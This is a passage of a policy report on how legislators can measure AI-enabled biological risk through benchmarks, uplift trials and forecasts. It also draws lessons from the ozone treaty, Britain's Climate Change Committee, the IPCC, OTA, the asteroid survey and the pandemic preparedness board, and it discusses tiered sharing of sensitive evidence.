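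In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, which combined biology with software. In laboratory checks, a robot running scripts from one OpenAI model assembled the intended DNA. This is evidence that agents can do some computer work that succeeds in the laboratory, though the robot was doing a narrow job that people had set up.

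AI agents may also make an index's assumptions about which tools are available less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), of whether agents can recreate tools whose developers have released only partial information. If they can, assessors will have to treat some withheld tools as more accessible than they appear.

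### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

People who doubt that AI adds much to biological risk often point to tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. If an attack depends on it, a chatbot that answers every written question correctly still won't turn a novice into a serious threat.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that building biological weapons takes hands-on knowledge that is hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and past efforts to document difficult work with viruses. From these cases they conclude that AI models can describe much of what makes a technical project succeed. They also questioned three 2024 models about a virology task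 relevant to weapons, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models of that period, finding no good evidence that getting information from a chatbot meaningfully raised the risk compared with having internet access. Hong's trial seems to support this view, since it used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did and still found no clear increase in completed work.

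But the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Brent and McKelvey showed what knowledgeable people could get from a model. Such people know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, while Hong and colleagues suspect that many of their novices could do neither. However, 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

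In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak arrange laboratory skills along a spectrum. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for security, but they accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices.

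This is more useful than asking whether tacit knowledge matters. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that the need for manual skill protects less than many people assume, and Hong's results fit that view for cell culture. The results on assembling DNA and producing a virus suggest that these harder tasks still stop most novices, though bad advice from 2025 models may account for some of the failures.

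AI could weaken different parts of the barrier at different times. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) predicted that laboratory robots that follow plain-language commands would reduce the need for "somatic" tacit knowledge (roughly, muscle memory). Reilly and colleagues tested something closer to expert judgment when they asked agents to choose the next experiment. A sharp rise from 41% on that kind of test would be more worrying than another high score on a test of facts.

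### From test results to estimated risk

Even a perfect trial would measure only laboratory success, but legislators want to know about outbreaks. In August 2025, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran Hong's trial, asked the Forecasting Research Institute to help connect the two. Before anyone had seen the trial's results, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

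Most forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed, especially with AI. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, although the groups were too small to show convincingly that one was more accurate than another.

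The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results of the trial, and the median fell to 0.2%.

They then considered what later trials might find:

| Success at the core laboratory tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
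|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk should rise more slowly than laboratory success, because an attacker also has to complete the other stages and because the forecast includes accidents and attacks by people who don't need AI.

Small changes in these probabilities can still justify paying for measurement. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% in the chance of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion adds $4 billion to that year's expected damage. A trial that cost a few million dollars would be good value if it gave legislators a reasonable chance of noticing such a change and reducing the risk.

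But legislators shouldn't treat the percentages as measurements. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasts in the second survey were much closer together, but the participants had seen one another's answers, and people can converge on a wrong number. The forecasters also expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures look less certain now that Rodriguez and colleagues have found that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back. Parry and colleagues themselves note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

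### What a legislature can infer

| Instrument | Reasonable inference | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Models are getting better at certain tasks, especially if scores on unsaturated tasks rise | Whether people can turn the model's ability into a physical result |
| Uplift trials | How much certain models helped certain people at one time, and which effects are too large to fit the data | How much newer models help, or how much experts gain |
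| Indices of biological tools | Which tools need closer review or stronger safeguards | How many people can use them, and whether the designs work |

A rising score on a hard benchmark is a good reason to commission a trial or a closer evaluation, but on its own it is weak evidence that an attack has become more likely. If a new model scores no higher than an old one, legislators should check whether the benchmark has saturated and whether the new model refused more questions before they treat the result as reassuring.

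A trial gives better evidence about people, but legislators need to know its date, participants and confidence interval. A null result from undergraduates using 2025 models is a reason to doubt claims of enormous uplift in 2025, but it is little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model released in late 2026.

Because an index rates tools on their potential for misuse, a committee can reasonably use it to decide which tools deserve safeguards, even before anyone has run a trial. The committee can't reasonably use those ratings to estimate how many attacks will follow.

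Götting proposes a way to connect cheap tests with expensive trials. Researchers would record how participants use AI, identify the mistakes that hold them back, and turn those mistakes into benchmark tasks to run on every new model. If models start to avoid the mistakes, legislators have a specific reason to think the old trial's results no longer apply. Researchers would still need to run an occasional new trial to check that success on the tasks predicts success in the laboratory.

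## Whether regular assessments lead to legislation: evidence from other risks

Even a perfect measurement reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it. People who propose standing assessments of AI and biology generally hope that regular reports will lead to laws. AI assessments are too new to test that hope, but governments have commissioned regular assessments of other dangers for decades, so we can check whether laws followed.

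The six cases below range from expert findings that feed into binding rules to an expert warning that almost nobody acted on. They are too few and too different to prove what causes legislation, but they cover most of the arrangements a legislature could copy.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The science was still unsettled, so the negotiators built reviews into the treaty. Under Article 6, member countries must reassess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived page about these experts, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the process in 1988 with four panels, on science,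 environmental effects, technology and economics.

The unusual part comes after the panels report. If countries want tighter limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, they can "adjust" the treaty instead of amending it. The text published by UNEP sets out the procedure:

1. A country proposes an adjustment, such as an earlier date for ending production of a chemical.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to every member country at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
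3. The countries try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Unless the countries choose another date, it takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

A proposal can therefore become binding international law in about a year, and no parliament has to ratify it. Covering a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The voting rule was different in UNEP's earlier text, which required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave the heaviest users much more influence.

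Countries used the procedure quickly. In 1987 they had agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The chairs of the four panels briefed the head of UNEP, who then set out reasons for amending the treaty in a note to the members' first working group (UNEP). In 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. UNEP's treaty handbook lists eight years between 1990 and 2018 in which members adopted adjustments or amendments. Members sometimes linked these changes explicitly to the experts' work. For example, UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* states that they acted "on the basis of the assessments" that Article 6 requires.

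UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. If they keep their current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

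The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out if the treaty's members shorten their schedule. Congress therefore didn't have to vote again each time the experts found that the problem was worse than they had thought.

The procedure works only for what the treaty controls. Factories also use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials ("feedstocks") for other products, and the treaty exempts this use. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption was based on the assumption that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

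Scientists found this problem, but the treaty's members can't fix it as easily as they moved the date for CFCs. The exemption is part of how the treaty defines production, so removing it would probably take an amendment. An AI law that covered only general-purpose models would have the same weakness, even if an agency could tighten the law's rules quickly.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

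The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 comes closest to imposing a full duty to respond. It created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts that advises the government and reports to Parliament. The Act gives the Committee two ways to force a decision.

The first is an annual progress report, such as the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The Committee normally delivers it by the end of June, and the government normally has to respond to the report's points by 15 October. The response also goes to Parliament, so legislators can compare it with the report.

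The second is advice on carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over five years. Ministers have to set each budget about twelve years before it begins, after considering the Committee's advice, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve it. Ministers can choose a different level from the one the Committee recommended, but they must publish their reasons.

In early 2025, the Committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, which would put emissions about 87% below their 1990 level. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) reports that the government accepted the figure and Parliament passed it into law in 2026. The Committee's advice on the long-term target became law even faster. On 2 May 2019 it recommended that the UK cut its net emissions to zero by 2050,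 and Parliament had made this law by 27 June, eight weeks later. Parliament could act so quickly because the 2008 Act let ministers change the target by an order that both Houses approved, without a new act.

The Climate Change Committee has had less success with the policies needed to meet the targets. In its reply to a parliamentary committee, the government accepted the 535 million tonnes but rejected or deferred several recommendations on detailed planning, according to a summary of the Environmental Audit Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). On another occasion, ministers told the Climate Change Committee that "we have to be realistic" and turned down proposals that they said would force costly changes on families (Holder, in *'We have to be realistic'*).

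UK emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025 and the country is on track for its fourth and fifth carbon budgets, but transport and buildings are lagging, according to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026). Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reports that the Committee sees "significant risks" to the net-zero targets unless electrification speeds up.

The duty to respond therefore led to legislated targets more reliably than to the installation of heat pumps. It also carries no strong penalty. The House of Commons ordered the printing of the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) on 29 October, two weeks after the usual date. Parliament can also remove the duty. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, most of whose MPs had supported the Act in 2008, promised to repeal it.

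### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Several AI assessments are modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research, and governments approve its summaries line by line. It completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, but governments don't have to act on them.

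Governments have still used the reports. The panel's first assessment informed the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention. The British net-zero law also began with an IPCC report, published on 8 October 2018, on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. A week later, British ministers asked the Climate Change Committee whether the country should change its target. The new target became law less than nine months after the report was published.

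Members of Congress could read the same report, but they had no equivalent of the Committee and no deadline for a response. Congress passed its first really large climate law in 2022, 32 years after the panel's first assessment, and cut back much of it in 2025. Some of the difference between the two countries surely comes from politics (the United States produces far more oil and gas), but the British government also had a procedure for turning a scientific finding into a decision.

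The IPCC is now in trouble, partly because its reports have become more closely tied to decisions. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". The next one ends in late 2028, and governments disagree about whether all three parts of the panel's seventh assessment should be ready for it. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that wanted the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out later.

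Opponents of the early timetable have a practical argument. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing everything in time would mean doing the work in less than three years. They also see the timetable as "politicising" the science. One option would deliver all three reports between May and September 2028, while another would leave the last one until July 2029.

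The governments also couldn't agree on a budget in October, which left the panel with a "serious funding crisis". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the panel's work on climate science, said work could go on, but "under very difficult conditions".

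A report on AI is more useful when it arrives just before a decision, but that timing also gives a government that dislikes the likely decision a reason to delay the report. A schedule written into law, as in the British and ozone cases, makes delay harder because opponents would have to change the law rather than just withhold their agreement.

### The office that Congress closed

For more than two decades, Congress had its own experts on new technology at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to give early warning of the benefits and harms that technologies might bring. In the founding law, Congress intended the office's work to be a factor in considering legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office,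 and committees asked it for studies.

By the time the office closed in 1995, it had produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), or more than 30 a year. One was a 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, so Congress once employed people who could have begun the assessment it now lacks.

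Some of this work seems to have influenced the law. In 1983 the office reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found it weak for most uses, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them on staff. But the law came five years after the review, and trade unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning for the change. Nobody had to respond to the office's reports, so it is hard to tell how often they changed a vote.

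The office closed because a new majority wanted to save money and show that it could cut its own staff. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the closure was still a proposal, describes the Republican plan to eliminate the office as part of the party's "Contract With America". The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

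Closing the office saved little money. It had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million in 1995, or $37 million in 2019 dollars, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*. That is about 6% of what Congress spent on its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in 2019. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen it by providing money in a spending bill.

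Other bodies filled the gap slowly. GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year, according to Sargent's Congressional Research Service history. Many of OTA's 750 publications were short, so the two counts aren't fully comparable, but the drop is still large. In 2019, on instructions from Congress, GAO created a science and technology office and announced plans to expand its team of analysts from 49 to 140.

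The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about whether OTA's model worked, whether it carries too much political baggage and whether it suits Congress's current needs. In a review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO's ability to do this work (Congressional Research Service).

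For AI and biology, the closure shows the risk of relying on the goodwill of one Congress. An office that serves only legislators has few outside defenders, and its budget is easy to cut because voters lose nothing directly.

### The asteroid survey

In 2005 Congress was more specific, directing NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region. NASA was already close to finding 90% of those at least a kilometre across, an easier task that it completed in 2010, SciTechDaily reports.

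The law set a clear target, with a number, a date and an agency responsible for meeting it. But in 2010, five years after the law passed, Congress still had not given the survey dedicated funding, although NASA kept searching with existing telescopes.

NASA later acknowledged that it did not expect to meet the 2020 goal. By then astronomers had found just under 8,000 of an estimated 25,000 objects, or about 32%, and were adding about 500 a year (NASA). Years after the deadline, the chair of a House subcommittee put the figure at about 44%, according to the space news site Inside Outer Space. At 500 a year, finding the 11,500 or so still needed to meet the goal would take another 23 years, though new telescopes should speed this up.

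The most important of these is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat of dark asteroids. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), it should reach the 90% target after 10 to 12 years of operation. But funding constraints delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. If it launches in 2028 and works as planned, NASA will meet the target between about 2038 and 2040, roughly two decades late.

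The target still had some effect. The telescope had been a finalist in a competition against other science missions. When NASA decided in 2019 to go ahead with it, officials said it made sense to assign the mission directly because Congress had put its main goal into law (SpaceNews). The target also made the failure easy to see, because legislators can compare 44% with 90% without scientific training. NASA's inspector general has audited the programme since 2014.

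AI testing could resemble the asteroid survey. Congress could easily order an agency to evaluate 90% of frontier models for biological risk before release. Without money for testers, many models could go untested, even if the agency kept a precise count of them.

### The pandemic warning of September 2019

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in May 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic. Its 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts were to assess how well the world could protect itself from health emergencies. The Board's initial term was five years, and it had no power over any government. Germany and three private organisations, including the Gates Foundation, paid for its secretariat.

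*A World at Risk* (2019), the first report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, and said the world "is not prepared." It listed seven urgent actions, each with signs of progress that the Board wanted to see by September 2020. One of these signs was the UN running at least two large training exercises, including one on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen.

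COVID-19 emerged about three months later. It had killed about a million people by September 2020, the Board's deadline, and the World Health Organization's count has since passed seven million (Global Issues, *The race to build a pandemic-proof world*, 2026).

Three months is too short for any government to build vaccine factories, so the Board might have had more effect with more time. But governments had already had years to act on similar advice. The Board reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels had made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. It found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all, and blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect".

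Legislation came after the COVID-19 disaster. Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, and members of the World Health Organization revised their binding health regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, although they are still negotiating an essential part of it. Even so, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded in its May 2026 report, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, that the world was not safer from pandemics. According to the report, poor countries affected by mpox waited almost two years for vaccines, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

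The Board's mandate ends this year, and it has asked governments to replace it with a permanent, independent monitor. In *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026), the Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and health experts, describes existing monitoring as fragmented, underfunded and largely voluntary or self-reported, with few incentives for countries to comply.

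The Board was due to launch its closing report, on eight years of monitoring, in Berlin on 12 October 2026 (World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report* (2026)). The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness the same day by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. A civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but found "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments" (quoted in Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026)).

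### What went with legal change

The table sets the six cases against the five parts of an assessment mechanism.

| | Mandate | Access to evidence | Method of judgment | Audience | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | Ozone layer and alternatives to harmful chemicals, at least every four years | Published science; production data that countries must report | Expert assessment | Treaty members | Members must review controls and can tighten them by vote |
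| Climate Change Committee | UK emissions, yearly; advice on each carbon budget | Official data and commissioned research | Committee's analysis | Parliament and ministers | Government must answer, and explain if it rejects a budget |
| IPCC | Climate change, every six or seven years on average | Published research | Authors' synthesis; governments approve summaries | Governments | None |
| OTA | Technologies that Congress asked about | Research, agencies and outside experts | Staff analysis | Congressional committees | None |
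| Asteroid survey | Find 90% of objects over 140 metres by 2020 | Telescopes | Count against an estimated total | Congress | NASA must search; Congress need not pay |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | Readiness for health emergencies, about yearly | Commissioned papers and public data | Board's judgment | World leaders | None |

The law changed repeatedly in the two cases where someone already had the power to adjust it. Members of the Montreal Protocol could change a deadline without a new treaty, and British ministers could change a target without a new act. Each change still needed a vote, but on a specific proposal under an existing procedure. Legislators who received reports from OTA or the IPCC had to draft a new law, find sponsors and build a majority each time.

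A duty to respond seems to help most when attached to that kind of power. The British government has to set the next carbon budget anyway, so the Committee's advice arrives when ministers need a number. The Committee's annual report contains many more recommendations, but ministers often answer them with a paragraph of explanation. Congress could easily impose such a duty on an agency, but would struggle to impose it on itself because no court would order the Senate to vote.

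Measurable targets are more useful for exposing inaction than for preventing it. The Board's seven actions had indicators and a deadline, and the asteroid law had a percentage target, but missing these targets had no automatic consequences. The ozone treaty also set numerical limits, and they worked much better. Countries had to report how much of each chemical they produced, and the treaty could restrict trade with countries that did not join.

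Assessors need enough money to keep working. OTA lost that money in a single budget, and the IPCC nearly did this year. NASA had the assignment and the expertise for fifteen years but not the money for the telescope. The people who have to act on the findings also need money. Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries give up ozone-depleting chemicals, and without it many developing countries might have refused to join the treaty or to accept tighter controls.

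### Substitutes, alarm and prior agreement

The experts' influence is easy to overstate, particularly in the ozone case. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop. The treaty's panels had not yet delivered their first reports. Alternatives were also cheaper and easier to adopt than many users had feared, so countries might have moved the phase-out dates forward without any panels.

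The contrast with climate change suggests that this explains a lot. The IPCC began in the same year as the ozone panels and drew on similar scientific talent, but in 1990 nobody had a cheap replacement for coal and oil. Still, the ozone panels probably had some influence of their own. Their technology experts, many of whom worked in the industries concerned, told governments which uses of the chemicals could end and how soon, so delegates who wanted an earlier deadline could point to people who knew how to meet it.

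On this view, an assessment of AI and biology would be most likely to lead to law where the remedy imposes little burden. Screening DNA orders costs relatively little, and suppliers support it. Limits on publishing model weights would take away something researchers value, with no obvious substitute, so the same assessment might well lead to a screening law but no limits on weights.

Public alarm is a second rival explanation. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. NASA's budget for finding asteroids roughly doubled the following year. The pandemic laws came after millions of deaths, though experts had asked for many of the same measures beforehand.

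Alarm and assessment can work together, however. Frightened legislators want to act at once, and if nobody has prepared a sensible proposal, they may pass a bad law or argue until the fear fades, as happened in the Senate's AI talks in September 2026. The British Committee had an advantage in 2019 partly because it could finish a costed plan while public interest in climate change was unusually high. An assessment that leads to no legislation for four years while public concern is low may still be worth funding if a workable bill is ready when concern rises in the fifth year.

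Legislatures may create strong mechanisms only when they already intend to act, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. MPs passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously, and countries that signed the Montreal Protocol had already accepted that CFCs were a problem. In both cases the duty to review may have resulted from agreement as much as it caused later laws. If Congress copied the British duty without a similar level of agreement, it might get prompt responses but no change in policy.

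The duty can still be useful, because a procedure adopted while parties agree can keep working for some time after that agreement fades. The UK passed its seventh carbon budget in 2026, after the main opposition party had promised to repeal the Act. A bill on AI and biology could likewise set up the procedure while members are worried and leave the details to be adjusted later.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

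Scientists can publish everything they know about asteroids or ozone depletion without changing how the asteroids or chemicals behave. But a biological attacker might change plans after learning which models have weak safeguards or which abilities testers can't detect. Assessors therefore have to withhold some evidence about biological risk, even though public evidence gave several of these regimes much of their political force.

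Human intent also makes progress harder to measure. Astronomers estimate that there are 25,000 large near-Earth objects and can say what share they have found. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack if it became easier, so there is no total to measure against. Success is also harder to see than it is with ozone. WMO reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by about a third relative to the time before the ozone hole, so governments can see that the treaty works. If a country had no biological attacks in the ten years before an AI law or the ten years after it, legislators would learn almost nothing about whether the law had helped.

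Assessors of AI would also have less access to evidence than climate scientists do. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the atmosphere, so scientists can find emissions that companies have failed to report, but the evidence of what an unreleased AI model can do is on private companies' servers. None of the six bodies had to get most of its evidence from the firms it might lead legislators to regulate. Nuclear, banking and weapons inspectors face that problem much more directly.

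The number of companies is a partial exception. A handful of developers train the most capable general models, much as a small group of firms made most CFCs, so a government could negotiate with nearly all of them together. But there are far more biological AI tools, and many come from universities.

Speed is probably the largest difference. The 2026 ozone assessment can cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June, seven months before the full report is due on 31 December (NOAA). For ozone, that delay is reasonable because it allows careful review. At the pace METR measured, AI's time horizon on software tasks would grow nearly fourfold in those seven months, though its biological skill may well grow more slowly.

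The British system also depends on slow change. A government can set a carbon budget twelve years ahead because power stations and boilers last for decades, and companies need the notice. Nobody could sensibly set a limit in 2026 for the biological capabilities of AI in 2038. Congress could copy the procedure with much shorter intervals, such as the six-monthly reviews Pannu proposed for CAISI's list of capabilities. The ozone treaty's adjustment rule is fast for a treaty, but it requires six months' notice before the vote and normally another six months before the change takes effect. Two or three generations of AI models could come out in that time.

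## Who should see the evidence, and who should judge it

Some of the evidence that would let a legislator check an assessment of AI and biology might also help an attacker. Biosecurity researchers call such evidence an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads.

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot can help novices get past a laboratory problem that usually stops them. To check this finding, a scientist would want to know which model was tested, what the problem was and what the chatbot told people, but an attacker would want to know the same things.

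Secrecy also makes it harder for legislators and outside scientists to check the evidence. In their September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models can do. Classified testing would give some officials that insight, but most legislators would still depend on a summary. They would have to trust that its writer hadn't left out a dissenting view or downplayed how small the sample was. Outside scientists also couldn't correct mistakes. SecureBio and RAND discovered how much bad AI advice had held back novices in the largest laboratory trial, but only because they could read the participants' notebooks and chat records.

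Companies also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would let developers publish their safety reports with "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that those categories could cover almost anything. The blueprint's yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether it had redacted too much. Khan wants developers to file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, and wants someone to be responsible for settling disputes over redactions. California's SB 53 only requires developers to keep the unredacted copy themselves.

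### Sharing part of the evidence

A tiered report presents the same findings at several levels of detail. For a biological test of a chatbot, it might look like this:

| Reader | What the reader gets | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the model crossed a threshold, how it compares with last year's models, how many people took part and how uncertain the result is | The questions, the answers and the laboratory work involved |
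| Any member of Congress, in a secure room | Which stages of an attack became easier, which safeguards failed and where the testers disagreed | The questions and answers |
| Cleared committee staff and a few cleared outside scientists | Enough of the questions and answers to check the conclusion | Anything they don't need for that check |

If a safeguard failed, the testers could delay naming the model until its developer fixed the problem, much as security researchers often wait for a fix before disclosing a software flaw. A second cleared team could repeat the most important tests, which would partly make up for the lack of open peer review.

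Closed briefings are quicker to arrange than written reports, and they let members question the testers. But congressional staff need a security clearance and members don't, so a member may have to follow a virology briefing without the adviser who would normally help. Khan warns that the government lacks usable arrangements for sharing classified material in this field, and that setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

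Secure reading rooms give members more time with the evidence, but limit what they can do with it. From 2003 to 2016, members of Congress could read 28 classified pages of an inquiry into the September 11 attacks only in a secure room. Some who read them campaigned for their release, but couldn't tell voters what the pages said. A member who read an alarming biological assessment under the same rules could vote based on it, but would struggle to persuade anyone who hadn't read it.

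An attempt to publish conclusions while withholding methods has already failed once in biology. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave important details out of studies on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Officials couldn't find a practical way to give those details only to the scientists who needed them. Partly for that reason, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals published both studies in full. A law that requires tiered reports should therefore specify in advance who receives the withheld part and fund their clearances.

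### How other inspectors handle secrets

Inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and dangerous materials have worked with secret or commercially sensitive evidence for decades. They vary much more in what they publish than in what they can see. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectors.

| | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | They work at the plant and can go wherever regular employees can, without warning | Regular inspection reports, but few details about security |
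| US bank examiners | A bank's records, systems and staff, with permanent teams at the largest banks | Formal enforcement orders and large banks' stress-test results, but not ratings or examination reports |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Registered laboratories and their records, at least every three years and sometimes without notice | Yearly national totals, but not which laboratories hold what |
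| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared sites, and any other site in a member country if another member demands an inspection | Yearly totals and some reports on alleged chemical attacks |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Governments' reports about themselves, if they agree to publication |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reporting on mock attacks is the most useful precedent for Congress. The commission stages these attacks on nuclear plants at least once every three years, and the law requires it to report the results to two congressional committees each year, in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version can include the number of exercises that went badly without revealing how the attackers got in. With very little new drafting, Congress could require the same two versions for biological tests of AI models.

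Bank supervision shows the risk of relying on inspectors who see nearly everything but publish little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The public didn't know about them because supervisors keep such findings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. The review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. An AI examiner that kept its findings confidential could likewise know for months that a company's biological safeguards were weak, and if it didn't act, outsiders wouldn't know to step in.

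The Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before they can hold a listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Secrecy is easier to defend in this program, since a public list of laboratories with dangerous viruses would help thieves. Congress still receives a yearly count of thefts, losses and accidental releases. It would need roughly the same kind of count for AI misuse, since the names mostly don't matter to legislators.

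The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the most developed rules for protecting company secrets. If one country demands an inspection of a site in another, the host can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns some other way. This is called managed access. An AI company could do something similar by letting examiners test its model with their own questions on the company's computers, without letting them copy the model's weights. But no country has ever demanded such a chemical weapons inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined cheat. The organisation's record comes from routine work, including confirming in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

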